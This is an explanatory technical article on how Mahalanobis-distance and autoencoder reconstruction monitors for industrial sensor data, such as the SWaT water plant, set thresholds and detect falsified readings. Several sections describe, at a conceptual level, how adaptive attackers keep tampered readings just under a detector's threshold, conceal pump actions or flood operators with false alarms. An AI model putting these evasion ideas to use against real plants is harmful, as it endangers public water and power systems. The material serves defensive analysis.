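# Can Mahalanobis-distance and reconstruction-based detectors catch adversarial inputs in high-dimensional sensor data?

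## Sensor monitors and the adversary they face

A sensor monitor, or anomaly detector, is a program that compares a machine's readings with a statistical model of its normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Operators use these monitors in waterworks, power stations, aircraft and ground vehicles. Most of the methods were developed to find faults, such as a worn bearing, a leaking valve or a frozen sensor. Readings that an attacker has chosen to avoid the alarm are harder to detect.

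Much of the research on this case uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used benchmarks for industrial security. The plant's sensors measure tank levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry. *DAICS* (2020) describes a SWaT data set with one record a second for eleven days, 946,722 in all. Each record holds 25 sensor readings and 26 pump and valve states. Each of these 51 variables is a channel, and d is the number of channels. A record is therefore a point in d = 51 dimensions, which is all that "high-dimensional" means here.

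The channels do not move independently. For the level h in a tank, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use the balance

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{Q^{in}_k - Q^{out}_k}{A}$$

where Q is the volume flowing in or out during second k and A is the area of the tank's base. A record that breaks this equation is suspicious even if the level and both flows, taken singly, look ordinary. A plant has dozens of such relations, many of which nobody has written down, so its normal records fill only a thin part of the 51-dimensional space.

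### Three kinds of monitor

A per-channel monitor gives each channel its own limits and ignores the relations between channels. The limits may be engineering values, such as the highest permitted tank level, or statistical, such as three standard deviations either side of the mean. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) reviews a more sophisticated detector, PASAD, which models how a sensor's signal normally evolves over time, though still one sensor at a time. Per-channel alarms need little computation and are easy to interpret, because each one identifies the channel it came from. But a tank level that rises while the inlet valve is shut triggers no alarm if it stays within its limits.

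A Mahalanobis monitor is a joint monitor, meaning it computes one score from all the channels together. The score is the distance of a reading from the normal mean, scaled to account for the variance in each direction and the correlations between channels. The monitor compares the squared distance, D², with a threshold that usually comes from the chi-squared distribution. For example, two flow meters on the same pipe normally rise and fall together, so a record with one slightly high and the other slightly low has a large D² even though both meters stay within their own limits. Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka, in *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*, applied this method to aircraft with more than 50 channels. They found the plain version unworkable at that size, partly because it needs so much normal data, so they ran it on small groups of channels that depend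 on one another, typically two or three at a time.

A reconstruction monitor puts a trained model in place of the mean and the correlations. The usual choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in a reading and gives back its own version of it. Engineers train it on normal data only, expecting it to reproduce normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector of this type whose score is the mean squared reconstruction error

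$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

with x the reading and x̂ the network's version of it. The threshold is the value that 99.5% of the errors on the training data stay below, and the detector averages the score over a short window so that one noisy record does not set it off. That abnormal readings come back badly is an expectation, and training on normal data alone does nothing to guarantee it.

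### Two meanings of "adversarial input"

In machine learning, an adversarial input is one that is close to a natural input but that a model gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define it this way for images, and the definition also applies to sensor data. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) tested a network that estimates how much fuel an engine injects. Changes of at most 1% to one sensor's time series and 0.1% to a second input, about the size of ordinary sensor noise, raised the network's mean relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, sharply reduced the accuracy of six fault-diagnosis networks with small changes to vibration signals. In this kind of attack, the machine may be running normally,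 and the damage comes from someone acting on the model's wrong answer.

In control-system security, adversarial inputs are falsified readings that steer or hide a physical process, and the change need not be small. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that it matters a good deal where the falsification happens. If the attacker changes a reading on its way to the controller, the controller acts on the wrong number. In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported tank level drops by 0.5 mm a second for seven minutes, a total of 210 mm, to try to make the tank overflow. The monitor normally receives the same false value as the controller, an arrangement that *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) models as a malicious sensor. If the attacker changes the reading only between the controller and the monitor, the plant does not react, but an attacker who has also seized a pump can hide what the pump is doing, which is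 called a concealment attack. The Stuxnet malware both slowed nuclear centrifuges and falsified the reported readings, as Erba and colleagues recount.

It is less clear how often ordinary intruders try to conceal their attacks. In late July 2026, a coordinated campaign hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota and shut down the well and treatment plant of one small city, Braham, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) adds that the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The attacks show that intruders can reach plant controllers. WaterWorld describes disabled controls and disrupted communications but does not mention falsified readings. Stuxnet and a large body of laboratory work show that careful concealment is possible, but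 these reports give no evidence of it in the 2026 attacks.

Both kinds of adversarial input pose the same problem for the monitor. If x is the true reading and δ is the attacker's change, the monitor receives x + δ. An attacker who wants to fool a fuel estimator starts from a normal x and moves it away from normal operation, while one who wants to hide an overflow starts from an abnormal x and moves it back toward normal. In both cases the attacker must achieve the goal while keeping the score of x + δ below the threshold, and the monitor has only the received readings and a model of normal operation to detect the change.

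### What the attacker can read, write and know

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe attackers by three resources: access to read data, access to change it, and prior knowledge of the system, including its detector. An attacker can have some of these without the others. A replay attack, which replaces current readings with recorded normal ones, needs read and write access but no knowledge of the plant or the detector. A former engineer might have the knowledge but no access.

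An attacker can usually write to only some of the sensor channels. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) limits the attacker to at most B of the d channels, leaving the other d − B with their true readings. This makes the attack harder if the monitor checks the channels jointly, because the false readings have to be consistent with the true ones. Erba and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can read the whole network but write only at one substation from an attacker who can read and write only at that substation. The second has to guess the readings from the rest of the plant.

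An attacker's knowledge of a detector can range from nothing, to its general type, to its exact parameters and threshold. The attacker may also know more about one detector than about another in the same plant. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) assumes an insider who knows every parameter of the neural detector but can learn about the plant's separate rule checkers only by submitting data and seeing whether it passes.

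An oblivious attacker does not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows that a detector is in use and includes evading it in the objective, even if the attacker has to guess the detector's details. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors for altered images of handwritten digits, which caught 98% and 98.5% of the examples made by an oblivious attacker. When the attack took each detector into account, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Those were neural detectors attached to image classifiers, so the percentages do not transfer to a water plant. But there too, a detection rate measured against oblivious attackers does not show how well the detector will catch adaptive ones.

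### Why faults are poor stand-ins for attacks

Unlike a fault, an attack can push sensor readings in a chosen direction. Xue, Shen and colleagues write in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) that faults come from natural failure and wear, while attackers design their manipulations to get past the fault detector. A chi-squared detector that reacts to faulty sensors and actuators can miss an attack whose false measurements agree with the control commands. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) likewise identifies the main difference as the attacker's ability to study the system first and then target its weak parts.

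We can roughly estimate the attacker's advantage by assuming that the monitor responds only to a perturbation's whitened length, meaning its length in standard deviations after removing correlations, and that harm depends on movement along one direction. With d channels, a perturbation of length L in a random direction typically moves the harmful quantity by L/√d, while an attacker who knows the harmful direction can move it by L. With 51 channels, the attacker can therefore do about seven times the harm for the same chance of detection. Real faults do not point in random directions, since a stuck valve has its own signature, but nothing makes that signature match the direction that is most harmful or hardest to detect.

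The fuel-injection experiment supports the same conclusion. Even a version of the network trained on randomly noisy data went from 6.79% to 33.38% error when the attacker chose the noise. Lin and colleagues' tests of their monitor on a sensor stuck at a constant value and on a robot dragging a weight are therefore evidence about faults, and don't show how the monitor would perform against an attacker.

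### Measuring detection

Suppose a monitor flags every score above 6. Five normal readings score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and four tampered readings score 3, 7, 10 and 12.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that the monitor flags, here one in five (20%). Recall is the share of tampered readings that it flags, here three in four (0.75). Power is the probability that the monitor flags a tampered reading, and recall on a data set estimates it for the attacks in that data set. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random tampered reading scores higher than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here the tampered reading scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

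Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, because normal readings vastly outnumber tampered ones in most test sets. The detector that Erba and colleagues studied had an accuracy of 0.97 on one water data set but a recall of only 0.68, before anyone tried to evade it.

If the attacker learns the threshold and adjusts all four tampered readings to score 5.9, recall falls to zero. AUROC stays at 0.80 because each tampered reading still scores higher than four of the five normal ones, which gives 16 correctly ordered pairs out of 20. The operator could lower the threshold to 5.5 to catch all four, but an adaptive attacker would then adjust the readings to score 5.4. Urbina and colleagues object to receiver operating characteristic curves for this reason. The curve keeps the attacks fixed while the threshold moves, whereas their attacker prepares a new attack for each threshold and by construction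 is never detected.

The false-alarm rate is still meaningful under attack, and it limits how far the operator can lower the threshold. At one reading a second, a rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day. An attacker may even want more of them. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) lists, as a goal in its own right, flooding the operators with false alarms until they lose trust in the monitor.

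### The question in testable form

With detection ruled out by assumption, the thing left to measure is harm. For a given false-alarm rate and a given attacker, how much harm can the attacker do before an alarm? For a single reading the worst case is

$$\max_{\delta}\; H(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x+\delta) \le \tau_\alpha, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every channel } i \text{ the attacker cannot write}$$

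where S is the monitor's score, τ_α is the threshold that produces a false-alarm rate of α, and H is the harm in whatever unit matters, such as metres of water above the safe level. What the attacker can read, and what the attacker knows of S and τ_α, decide how near a real attack comes to this maximum.

For attacks that run over time, Urbina and colleagues plot the average time between false alarms against the largest undetected deviation per unit of time. *ConfGuard* (2026), a proposed safeguard for maintenance software built on language models, has similar aims: a false-alarm rate that the operator can set and a bound on the damage from an adaptive attacker. In one test on a working treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues let an undetected attacker drive the water towards a pH of 5, below which the acid damages membranes and pipes. Neither of the monitors they compared could prevent this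 indefinitely. The attacker needed less than three minutes against a monitor with a linear model of the process, and more than five against one with the best nonlinear model.

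## How the Mahalanobis check works and where its threshold comes from

To set up a Mahalanobis check, engineers collect n readings from normal operation and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For d channels, Σ is a d × d table with each channel's variance on the diagonal and measures of how each pair of channels varies together in the other cells. When a new reading x arrives, the monitor subtracts μ and whitens the difference, which means rotating and rescaling it so that normal readings would have uncorrelated components with a variance of 1. It then squares the components, adds them up and compares the sum, D², with a threshold.

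$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{z_k^2}{v_k}, \qquad z_k = u_k^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

The two expressions are equal. In the second, the vectors u_k are the principal components of the normal data, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance of normal readings along direction k is v_k, and the score z_k is the reading's distance from the mean in that direction. Dividing by v_k makes a deviation count more in directions where normal readings vary less.

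Suppose the readings of the two flow meters on one pipe are each expressed in standard deviations from their mean and have a correlation of 0.95. The principal components are the direction in which both readings rise together, with variance 1.95, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls, with variance 0.05. If both meters read one standard deviation high, D² is 2/1.95, or about 1. If one reads a standard deviation high and the other a standard deviation low, D² is 2/0.05 = 40.

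### The chi-squared threshold

If normal readings follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution and the engineers know μ and Σ exactly, the d ratios z_k/√v_k are independent standard normal variables. D² is the sum of their squares, so by definition it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. *The Relationship between the Mahalanobis Distance and the Chi-Squared Distribution* proves this through both principal components and whitening, and confirms the result on 1,000 simulated readings of ten channels. A squared standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d and variance 2d.

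For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with probability α. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) is a recent example of a detector with a threshold of this kind. At 1% the values are:

| Channels (d) | Mean of D² | Standard deviation of D² | 1% threshold for D² | The same threshold as a distance D |
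|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 135.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 1,107 | 33.3 |

Adding channels widens the gap between the mean and the threshold from 5.6 to 107, which affects how large a perturbation must be for the check to detect it.

With 1,000 channels, the distance of 33 standard deviations in the last column is only slightly more than usual, though it would be extreme for a single sensor. A normal reading has about one unit of squared deviation in each whitened direction, so its total distance from the mean is about √d, here 31.6. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, whatever the number of channels, and 98% of normal readings with d = 1,000 lie between 30.0 and 33.3. Normal readings therefore form a thin shell around the mean. The Gaussian density is highest at the mean itself, but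 few readings fall near it because the region has very little volume, and all of a reading's components would have to be small at once. With 100 channels, about seven normal readings in a million have a D² below 50.

The check flags readings beyond the outer edge of this shell but not those inside its inner edge. A reading with every channel exactly at its mean has D² = 0 and passes, although a plant with 100 noisy sensors would not produce one.

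### When the mean and covariance are estimates

In practice nobody knows μ and Σ, and the monitor uses estimates from n training readings. D² then goes by the name of Hotelling's T², after the statistician Harold Hotelling, and for a new Gaussian reading it no longer follows the chi-squared distribution. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* replaces the chi-squared limit with one from the F distribution, the distribution of a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. For single readings the exact result is

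$$D^2 \sim \frac{d\,(n+1)(n-1)}{n\,(n-d)}\;F_{d,\,n-d}$$

With 51 Gaussian channels, as many as SWaT has, the chi-squared threshold at 1% is 77.4. The formula shows what happens to an operator who uses that threshold anyway:

| Training readings (n) | Mean D² of new normal readings | Share of them above 77.4 | Correct 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108.5 | 85% | 203 |
| 200 | 69.4 | 28% | 114 |
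| 1,000 | 53.9 | 2.5% | 82.8 |
| 10,000 | 51.3 | 1.1% | 77.9 |

This problem doesn't show up in the training readings. They were used to estimate the mean and covariance, so they lie closer to the fitted model than new readings do. *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic* (Williams, Woodall and colleagues) gives the distribution of their D² as a scaled beta distribution with an upper limit of (n − 1)²/n. With 51 channels and 100 training readings, the training values average 50.5 and can't exceed 98. Almost none would reach the threshold of 77.4, so an operator who tested the monitor on its own training data would expect few alarms, then get them on 85% of normal new readings. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) gives a rule of thumb that D² within a sample behaves like a chi-squared variable once n and n − d both exceed 30. This example satisfies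 the rule, so satisfying it doesn't ensure that D² for new readings will follow the chi-squared distribution.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the same problem at d = 2,000, chosen to match the size of an image classifier's internal features. They drew training and test readings from one Gaussian distribution. With 5,000 training readings, an outlier was recognisable only beyond a distance of about 62, because the test readings themselves lay so far from the fitted model. With 20,000, that distance fell to about 50. If the model were known exactly, normal readings would lie at about 44.7.

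A day of plant data at one reading a second has 86,400 records of 51 channels, but successive records resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent records. If 99% of each channel's deviation from its mean carries over from one second to the next, the day's data estimates a variance about as well as 870 independent records would. That puts the operator near the third row of the table.

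The training data may also contain outliers, which inflate the covariance and pull the mean towards themselves. This lowers their own D² and can hide them. The minimum covariance determinant method deals with this by fitting the model to the subset of h readings with the smallest covariance determinant, in effect the most compact group. Its weak point is the choice of h, which Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, propose basing on the data. On measurements of 100 counterfeit banknotes, two conventional choices of h led the method to keep 79 and 82 notes in the final fit, and their rule kept 85. The true outliers in that sample are unknown, so the counts show only that the choice of h affects how many notes are kept. In Maciejewski and colleagues' high-dimensional simulations, the method put new normal readings even further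 from the model than the ordinary estimate did.

### Near-zero variances and shrinkage

Most of this trouble comes from the smallest v_k. With n ≤ d, the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least one direction, so the monitor cannot compute D². With somewhat more data, the covariance can be inverted, but the estimated variances are too spread out. For example, if 51 uncorrelated channels each have a true variance of 1, an estimate from 200 readings will have principal variances from about 0.25 to 2.3. Noise along the direction with the smallest estimated variance then counts about four times too much in D².

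Some variances are close to zero for physical reasons. Two meters on one pipe give nearly the same readings, and a channel derived from two others adds no new direction. A valve that never moved during training has a variance of exactly zero, so its first legitimate movement would give an infinite score.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It mixes the estimated covariance S with a simpler matrix, for example

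$$\Sigma_w = (1-w)\,S + w\,\bar v\, I$$

where v̄ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, and each variance v_k becomes (1 − w)v_k + w v̄, so none can fall below w v̄. This steadies the score, but at the expense of the directions in which the channels check one another most tightly. For the two flow meters, w = 0.1 raises the variance of their disagreement from 0.05 to 0.145, and D² for the contradictory reading falls from 40 to 13.8. After shrinkage D² doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution even for perfectly Gaussian data, so the threshold has to come from somewhere else.

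A more drastic version keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which avoids the unstable inverse by ignoring all correlations. Maciejewski and colleagues compared full, shared and diagonal covariances on image benchmarks and found that none was best on every benchmark.

Another option is to reduce d before fitting. Hyperspectral cameras record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, and D² is often used to find unusual pixels in their images, under the name of the Reed–Xiaoli detector. *SCOPE* (2025) argues that the growing number of bands calls for covariance estimators designed for high dimensions. Watson, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system*, instead summed the bands in threes, from 300 to 100, for a detector on board a drone. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71, and the time to process 7.2 seconds of images fell from 32 seconds to 7.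 They had 1.6 million pixels to fit the model to, so the gain cannot have come from easing a shortage of data. They think summing probably reduced the sensor noise.

### Normal data that are not Gaussian

Real sensors produce large deviations more often than a Gaussian model predicts. *Closed-form detector for solid sub-pixel targets in multivariate t-distributed background clutter* (2018) recommends the multivariate t distribution for such data. This distribution has the same elliptical contours as the Gaussian but heavier tails, and a parameter ν controls how heavy they are. *Generalized likelihood ratio test detector for a modified replacement model target* (2020) explains that the distribution approaches the Gaussian as ν grows, and that at ν ≤ 2 the tails are so heavy that the variance does not exist.

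Heavy tails raise the false-alarm rate much more when there are many channels. For t-distributed readings with ν = 10 and an exactly known covariance, the 1% chi-squared threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% with one channel and about 14% with 51. A t-distributed reading is equivalent to a Gaussian reading multiplied by a random factor that all channels share. With one channel, that factor adds little to the ordinary scatter. With 51, Gaussian readings lie at similar Mahalanobis distances from the mean, so a modest factor is enough to push a reading past the threshold.

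An operator could set the threshold without assuming any distribution. For any data with a known mean and covariance, the probability that D² reaches γ is at most d/γ, and *Image Anomalies* (2018) notes that no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for 51 channels, the threshold would have to be 5,100 instead of 77.4. This raises the distance threshold from 8.8 to 71, so an attacker's input could be about eight times as far from the mean without triggering an alarm.

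Machines with several operating modes cause a different problem. Suppose a pump runs half the time, with a flow of 10 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each state. A single Gaussian fitted to this data has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A flow of 5, which never occurs in normal operation, gets D² = 0. A flow of 12, twenty standard deviations away from the "on" mode, gets about 2, well below the threshold of 6.6. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) shows how to calculate the false-alarm rate of a single overall detector as a weighted combination of chi-squared detectors, one for each part of the noise. That corrects the alarm rate, but a flow of 5 would still score zero. A separate model for each mode does better, so Lin and colleagues treated a drone's take-off, constant-speed flight and landing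 as separate sets of normal data. This requires knowing which mode the machine is in.

The normal state can also drift, as filters clog and seasons change. A covariance computed from a long record includes this drift as ordinary variation, which makes the check too lenient. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research on an extreme case, a historical record with a lasting step change near its middle. When analysts searched that record for the change using the ordinary covariance, the chance of an alarm fell below the false-alarm rate, and it fell further as the step grew. Analysts can instead estimate the covariance from the differences between successive readings, which a single step hardly affects.

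Autocorrelation makes that alternative unreliable. If 99% of a deviation carries over from one second to the next, successive differences give only 1% of the true variance, and D² comes out about a hundred times too large. Another response to drift is to update the model as the plant runs. The monitor in *Adaptive Out-of-Control Point Pattern Detection in Sequential Random Finite Set Observations* (2025) does this after each observation that passes the check, but such a rule also lets a patient attacker shift the model.

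### Calibration on held-out data

Operators can avoid most of the distribution theory by measuring the false-alarm rate on held-out data. They fit μ and Σ on one part of the normal data, compute D² on the rest, and set the threshold from those held-out scores. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest. If the held-out readings and future normal readings are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new normal reading exceeds this threshold with probability at most 1%. That probability is an average over possible held-out sets, and the actual rate for any one set of 999 scores will usually lie between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

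This procedure corrects the false-alarm rate for estimation error, shrinkage and heavy tails, even if nobody knows which of them is present. It only moves the threshold, so it doesn't restore any sensitivity. The model fitted to 100 readings stops raising constant alarms once its threshold is about 203, but an anomaly must now score that high to be detected. The pump model still gives a flow of 5 a score of zero. Calibration also fails if the plant enters a mode missing from the held-out data, or drifts after the operator sets the threshold. The held-out data should come from a separate stretch of time, because neighbouring seconds are so alike that a random sample from the same days would mostly be near-copies of the training readings.

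Even a perfectly calibrated 1% false-alarm rate produces 864 false alarms a day at one reading a second, which is too many for most control rooms. Autocorrelation may group them into a few long episodes, which is easier on the staff but leaves the total unchanged. Getting down to one a day requires a rate of about 0.0012%. For 51 Gaussian channels with known parameters, that raises the threshold from 77 to about 105. Watson and colleagues let the person at the ground station adjust the threshold while looking at the image. That suits a search for unusual objects, where someone is already watching, better than a plant alarm that has to work unattended.

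### A threshold tested in an empty room

Held-out data can't directly set a threshold for very low alarm rates, because the sample lacks the rare scores that would determine it. In *Sensor Fusion for Intrusion Detection Under False Alarm Constraints*, Pugh, Kvam and Brewer faced this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, where they wanted an intrusion detector with a 0.1% chance of a single false alarm in a year. Setting that threshold empirically would take at least a year of background data, so they looked for a form of D² that followed the chi-squared distribution closely enough to extrapolate.

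They mounted eight infrared motion sensors around a shielded room, sampled each one 100 times a second, and recorded for days with the room closed and empty. The raw voltages failed a test of normality. They then split each sensor's signal into windows of 128 samples and converted each window into 128 frequency coefficients. Nearly all the coefficients looked Gaussian individually but not jointly, so D² over all 128 could not be expected to follow the chi-squared distribution. For each sensor, they therefore kept only the principal components that carried 95% of the signal's energy, nine of them in the example they describe. A goodness-of-fit test at the 0.001 level did not reject the chi-squared distribution for D² over those nine. When they summed D² across the eight sensors, the total's observed cumulative distribution differed from the theoretical one by at most about 0.006.

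The detector then flagged a person walking through the room, even when the team scaled the signals down until no sensor reached its manufacturer's recommended voltage for declaring an event.

This is good evidence that D² can follow the chi-squared distribution on real sensors after careful preparation, at least in the middle of the distribution. The evidence for the threshold is much weaker. A gap of 0.006 between the curves is small near the median, but it is more than half of a 1% false-alarm rate, and the yearly target is far stricter than 1%. Each window lasts 1.28 seconds, so a year has about 25 million of them, and a normal window must exceed the threshold only about once in 25 billion. A week in the empty room yields fewer than half a million windows for each sensor. Pugh and colleagues also excluded abnormal conditions, such as rapid heating or cooling by the ventilation system,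 which are likely to cause false alarms in a room that people use.

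## How large a perturbation must be before the chi-squared test notices it

Suppose an attacker picks a perturbation δ in advance and adds it to a reading x without having seen x. Expanding the square splits the monitor's score into three terms:

$$D^2(x+\delta) = D^2(x) + 2\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

D²(x) is the score of the unperturbed reading. The noncentrality λ is fixed and equals the square of the perturbation's whitened length. The middle term depends on how the perturbation lines up with the reading's noise. It is as likely to be negative as positive, but an attacker who sees x first can choose δ to make it negative.

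To find the distribution of the whole score, whiten the reading and turn the axes so that the perturbation points along the first one. If the data are Gaussian and the monitor has the true μ and Σ, then

$$D^2 = (w_1+\sqrt{\lambda})^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2$$

where the w's are independent standard normal variables. The perturbation shifts one of the d squares and leaves the others alone. Statisticians call a variable of this form noncentral chi-squared. The shifted square has mean 1 + λ and variance 2 + 4λ, and each of the others has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d + λ and variance 2(d + 2λ). The power is the probability that this variable exceeds the threshold, a formula that Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, apply to shifts between two sources of data, such as two devices recording the same person's sleep.

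The chance of detection depends on δ only through its whitened length, so two perturbations that look very different in physical units can be equally likely to be detected. In a 51-channel monitor where the two flow meters have a correlation of 0.95 and are unrelated to the other channels, raising both readings by one standard deviation gives a whitened length of about 1.0. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags this change 1.3% of the time. Raising one reading and lowering the other by the same amount gives a length of 6.3, which the monitor flags about 80% of the time.

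### Growth with the number of channels

The squares that the perturbation doesn't change still vary from reading to reading, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √(2d). The threshold has to allow for this variation. With many channels, the 1% threshold is roughly d + 2.33√(2d), so the mean score of a tampered reading reaches it only when λ is about 3.3√d. The perturbation's whitened length is √λ, so it must be about 1.8 times the fourth root of d.

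That approximation is poor for small d. The exact values for a 1% false-alarm rate are:

| Channels (d) | Whitened length caught half the time | Length caught 90% of the time | Chance of catching a length of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 3.86 | 66% |
| 10 | 3.76 | 5.19 | 26% |
| 100 | 6.05 | 7.90 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.38 | 13.15 | 1.7% |

Going from 100 channels to 1,000 raises the perturbation length that the test catches half the time by a factor of 1.72, close to the 1.78 that the fourth root predicts. This growth is slow, but it has a large effect on the last column. With 1,000 channels, a perturbation of length 3 adds 9 to a score whose standard deviation is about 45, and the monitor flags it only 1.7% of the time at a threshold that flags 1% of normal readings. The weakness is well known in manufacturing, where *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process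 Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the Hotelling T² chart as insensitive to small shifts in a process.

Detection becomes easy once λ is several times √d. In a 256-dimensional example from Aimoldin and colleagues, λ is 128, or eight times √d, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift with probability 0.999.

A lower false-alarm rate also raises the perturbation length needed for detection. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (Kim, 2026) derives how λ depends on the false-alarm rate α and the permitted chance of a miss β when both may be small. Up to constant factors, the λ needed is the larger of √(dJ) and J, where J is comparable to log(1/α) + log(1/β). Because the error rates enter only through logarithms, even a very strict false-alarm rate raises the length only modestly. For 51 channels, cutting false alarms from 864 a day to one a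 day raises the perturbation length that the test catches half the time from 5.2 to about 7.4.

A new channel can also increase λ, so operators should not necessarily monitor as few channels as possible. Suppose a 51-channel monitor includes only one of the two flow meters, which is unrelated to the other channels, and an attacker raises its reading by one standard deviation, so λ is 1. Adding the second meter, which the attacker cannot write to, raises λ to 10.3 because the two readings no longer match. The extra channel raises the λ needed for detection by only about 0.2. A channel unrelated to anything the attacker can change raises the λ needed by the same small amount but leaves the attack's λ unchanged. Hundreds of such channels account for most of the decline in the table.

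### The price of not knowing the direction

The chi-squared test looks in every direction at once. To see what this costs, suppose the operator knows exactly which δ the attacker would use and only has to decide whether a given reading contains it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on choosing between two known distributions, gives the most powerful test for any false-alarm rate. As *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) states it for a series of independent observations, the optimal rule compares the sum of their log-likelihood ratios with a threshold. A log-likelihood ratio measures how much better one distribution explains an observation than the other does. For one Gaussian reading, the rule reduces to a threshold on

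$$T = \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

which is a weighted sum of the channels. T is a standard normal variable for a normal reading, and the perturbation shifts its mean to √λ without changing its variance. At a 1% false-alarm rate the threshold is 2.33, so the test catches a perturbation of length 3 with probability 75%. The number of channels appears nowhere in this calculation. If the operator knows the line along which the attacker will push but not which way, the test needs a limit on both sides and its power is the 66% in the table's first row.

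With 1,000 channels, a monitor built to detect perturbations in that direction has a 75% chance of catching the same perturbation, while the chi-squared test has a 1.7% chance. No other score could close this gap while covering every direction equally. Aimoldin and colleagues prove that the chi-squared test is minimax for perturbations of a fixed whitened length, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher power in its own worst direction.

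If the attacker draws the perturbation's direction at random, with all directions equally likely after whitening, perturbed readings follow a single known distribution, a mixture over all directions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then applies again. By symmetry, the likelihood ratio depends only on a reading's distance from the mean and rises with it, so the best test flags large distances, as the chi-squared test does. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher average power over the directions, and no test's power in its worst direction can exceed its average. The chi-squared test has the same power in every direction, so its worst-case power equals its average and no other test's worst-case power can be higher.

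Aimoldin and colleagues also show that when λ is small compared with √d, every test's power in its worst direction falls towards the false-alarm rate as d grows. Kim proves a similar limit using a hard case in which every whitened coordinate shifts by the same small amount, up or down at random. If a perturbation of length 10 is spread this way over 1,000 coordinates, each one moves by about a third of a standard deviation. No single coordinate shifts enough to stand out, and a monitor that doesn't know the pattern of signs cannot add up the small shifts.

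Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit (2017), in *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, treat these as two cases of a more general problem in which the normal mean may lie anywhere in a convex region. With n readings averaged, the distance needed for reliable detection is of order d^(1/4)/√n when the region is a single point. It falls to order 1/√n when the region is a half-space, where normal operation stays on one side of a flat boundary, and the problem is then essentially the one-dimensional Neyman–Pearson test. If normal operation allows each of the d means to take any value up to its own limit, the distance rises to close to √d/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. This matters for plants whose set points change legitimately, since part of any deviation may then be permitted.

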